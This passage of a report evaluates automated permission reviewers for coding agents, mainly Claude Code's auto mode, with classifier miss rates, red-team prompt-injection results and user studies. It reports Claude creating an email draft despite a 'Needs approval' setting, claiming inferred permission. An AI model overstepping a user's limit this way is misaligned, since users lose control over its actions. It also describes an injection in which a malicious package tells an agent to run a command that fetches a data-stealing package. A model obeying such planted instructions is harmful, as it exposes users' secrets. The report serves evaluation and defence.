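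The classifier missed 64 of the 91 actions it reviewed (70.3%). The other 51 misses never reached it because they belonged to categories that auto mode passes without review, such as edits inside the project. A better classifier would not catch those unless Anthropic also sent it more actions, which would make the agent slower.

### Injected instructions

Anthropic also hired two outside companies to attack auto mode. One of them, the AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that succeeded, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Anthropic had seen and a set Apollo had withheld. On the withheld set alone, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the improvement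 extended to attacks Anthropic had not seen.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But this is weak evidence for auto mode itself, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly every attack without its reviewer. With the bypass flag on, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded, or about two in 2,160 if that average covers the same three models.

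The results for OpenAI's agent are better evidence that automated review can stop injected instructions. With full access, 137 of 720 attacks (19.03%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. With OpenAI's reviewer on, 42 succeeded, a reduction of 69%. The attackers had developed their methods against an older Claude model, which doesn't obviously favour Claude. But Trajectory Labs left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools, and OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published.

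In October 2025, Simon Willison had rejected using AI to detect attacks because it doesn't work every time. Auto mode partly persuaded him. The day after the announcement, he agreed that it was better than asking for constant approval, since people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't stay careful. But 11% of the dangerous commands had still got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. An Anthropic employee had joked that the post should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta".

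Willison described an attack that he thought no version of auto mode could handle. A malicious software package includes an instruction that the agent must run `uvx fetch-model-files .` before the tests. That command downloads a second package, which steals all the data it can reach. The classifier's input is a developer's request to run the tests and a command that appears to fetch test files. A sandbox that holds no secrets would limit the theft even if the classifier allowed the command. Willison decided to work harder on a practical way to run agents without access to anything harmful, because the best models had proved so good at getting through firewalls when they trusted the source of their instructions.

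### Independent studies of permission designs

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan, who had no funding from an AI company, compared automated review with human approval. The 113 participants had no software background, and the simulated agent handled email, travel and money instead of code. One group decided whether to approve each of the agent's 18 actions. For another group, an AI model allowed eight of these actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached.

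The model had therefore flagged every overreaching action for a human decision, and participants blocked 54% of them. The group that saw every action blocked 60%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Auto mode in Claude Code blocks such actions itself and asks the user only after repeated blocks, so Yan's figures do not measure how well it works. They suggest that when a reviewer refers doubtful actions to a person, that person's mistakes can still let overreach through. However, blocking outright can stop actions that users want. One of the seven actions was an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 84% of the group with automated review wanted the agent to make it.

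Yan's participants, who caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, read short descriptions in everyday language in a study that took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were wrong. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad shell command in a long run of good ones. Their 13.6% catch rate therefore applies to one kind of prompt, and people may do much better with another. In Vance's experiment with phone apps, people continued to reject more of the risky apps when the appearance of the warnings kept changing. Anthropic compared auto mode with its existing prompts, not with improved ones.

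Participants in all three of Yan's groups felt about equally in control, although the group that wrote its own rules blocked the least. Developers who feel safer with one kind of control may likewise be wrong about which kind protects them best.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) object less to errors than to who makes the decisions. They reviewed 21 research proposals and tried five commercial products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The companies tended to offer either constant prompts or an AI reviewer that users could barely inspect or adjust. When the researchers set a tool to "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, Claude created an email draft without asking, and explained that it had inferred permission from their request. Users could not turn this behaviour off without giving up the tool or blocking it.

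Claude Code's auto mode, which Michael and Roesner mention in passing, is only partly opaque. Users can turn it off, print its default rules and add their own, but nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the classifier. Because Anthropic has not released the source, *Ajar* (2026) had to test auto mode from inside Claude Code, on the commands its model chose to issue. The paper reports that auto mode allowed every command tested when the instruction was in the user's own message. This fits the design, which treats a user's request as permission. A developer who pastes in a block of instructions from a tutorial may therefore be approving whatever the tutorial's author wanted.

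A model's judgement can also vary from one run to the next, whereas a deny rule gives the same answer every time. Yan tested a different classifier, built on Claude Sonnet 5, by asking it ten times to describe what each of 20 software tools could do. It was consistent about the ten clear ones, but its answers varied on what kind of action five of the ten difficult ones performed. Hightower (2026), in *Claude Code*, supports auto mode and compares its doubters to drivers who think they are safer than a self-driving car, but the article's headline is the warning "The Classifier Is Not a Policy."

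### Reviewers from OpenAI, Cursor and Amazon

OpenAI's Auto-review addresses the interruptions that had led Codex users to switch to full access. When Michael and Roesner tried it, the feature was off by default, and users who turned it on had to use it for every tool in the session. Codex's sandbox still handles most actions without review. Cursor's standard mode likewise sends its reviewing model only the actions that its allowlist and sandbox don't cover.

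"Approve for me", Amazon's automated review in Kiro, asks questions more readily than auto mode does. If the reviewing model is unsure about an action, the user decides. In a week of internal use, according to Giri and Raina, permission rules settled about 70% of actions and the model reviewed the other 30%, sending about 2% of those to the user. That is roughly six questions per 1,000 actions, compared with 158 per 1,000 in the earlier sample of Kiro sessions. Amazon's own staff may work differently from its customers, and the six don't include questions that the users' own rules required. Amazon published no figures on how many dangerous actions the model missed.

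Amazon left the feature off by default and charges customers for each action the model reviews. The old `trust-all-tools` setting has no such charge and no approval prompts, so people who chose it for convenience have little reason to switch unless they worry about the risk.

### Whether people gave up the bypass flag

Anthropic presented auto mode in March as a safer alternative to `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. If an agent attempted ten dangerous actions, the flag would let all ten through. Auto mode would let through about one at the rate in the August experiment, two at the rate for the 52 real cases, and eight at the rate in the study of ambiguous requests, so even at the highest of these rates it is an improvement for people who use the flag. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who read every prompt carefully.

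The new default mostly reached people who had been answering prompts rather than using the flag, because it applies to those who had never chosen a mode. Someone who had saved another default might see an offer to switch, but kept their setting unless they accepted. A developer with an alias like `claude-yolo` still starts in bypass mode, because an option passed at launch overrides the built-in default.

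Anthropic has made the flag less convenient than auto mode in small ways. Users can normally switch to auto mode by pressing Shift+Tab during a session, but they can switch to bypass mode that way only if they enabled it at launch or in their settings. A project's shared settings file can no longer turn on either mode. If a developer copies a project whose shared settings specify bypass mode, Claude Code starts in Manual mode instead, so permissive settings can no longer spread this way without anyone deciding to use them.

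At least one company, Gusto, adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of prompts and were starting to bypass them with the flag, according to Anthropic. Neither company has published how many engineers did so before and after. Anthropic also reports that people on Team and Enterprise plans who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The most active developers may have been the first to adopt it, so the figure doesn't show that auto mode caused the increase. But it gives developers a reason other than safety to try auto mode.

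It is unknown whether fewer people now use the flag. The figure of a quarter of interactive sessions predates the new default, and Anthropic does not seem to have published a later one. Amazon's 13.4% for `trust-all-tools` is also from before Kiro offered an alternative.

Anthropic could probably tell from its own records whether the new default reduced use of the flag. For several weeks after 14 August, auto mode was the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans but not for Enterprise and cloud customers. If use of the flag fell in the first group and held steady in the second, the default would be the most likely cause. Since 15 October, Claude Code's usage logs have been able to record the permission mode and the classifier's verdict for each action, so companies can make a smaller version of this comparison themselves.
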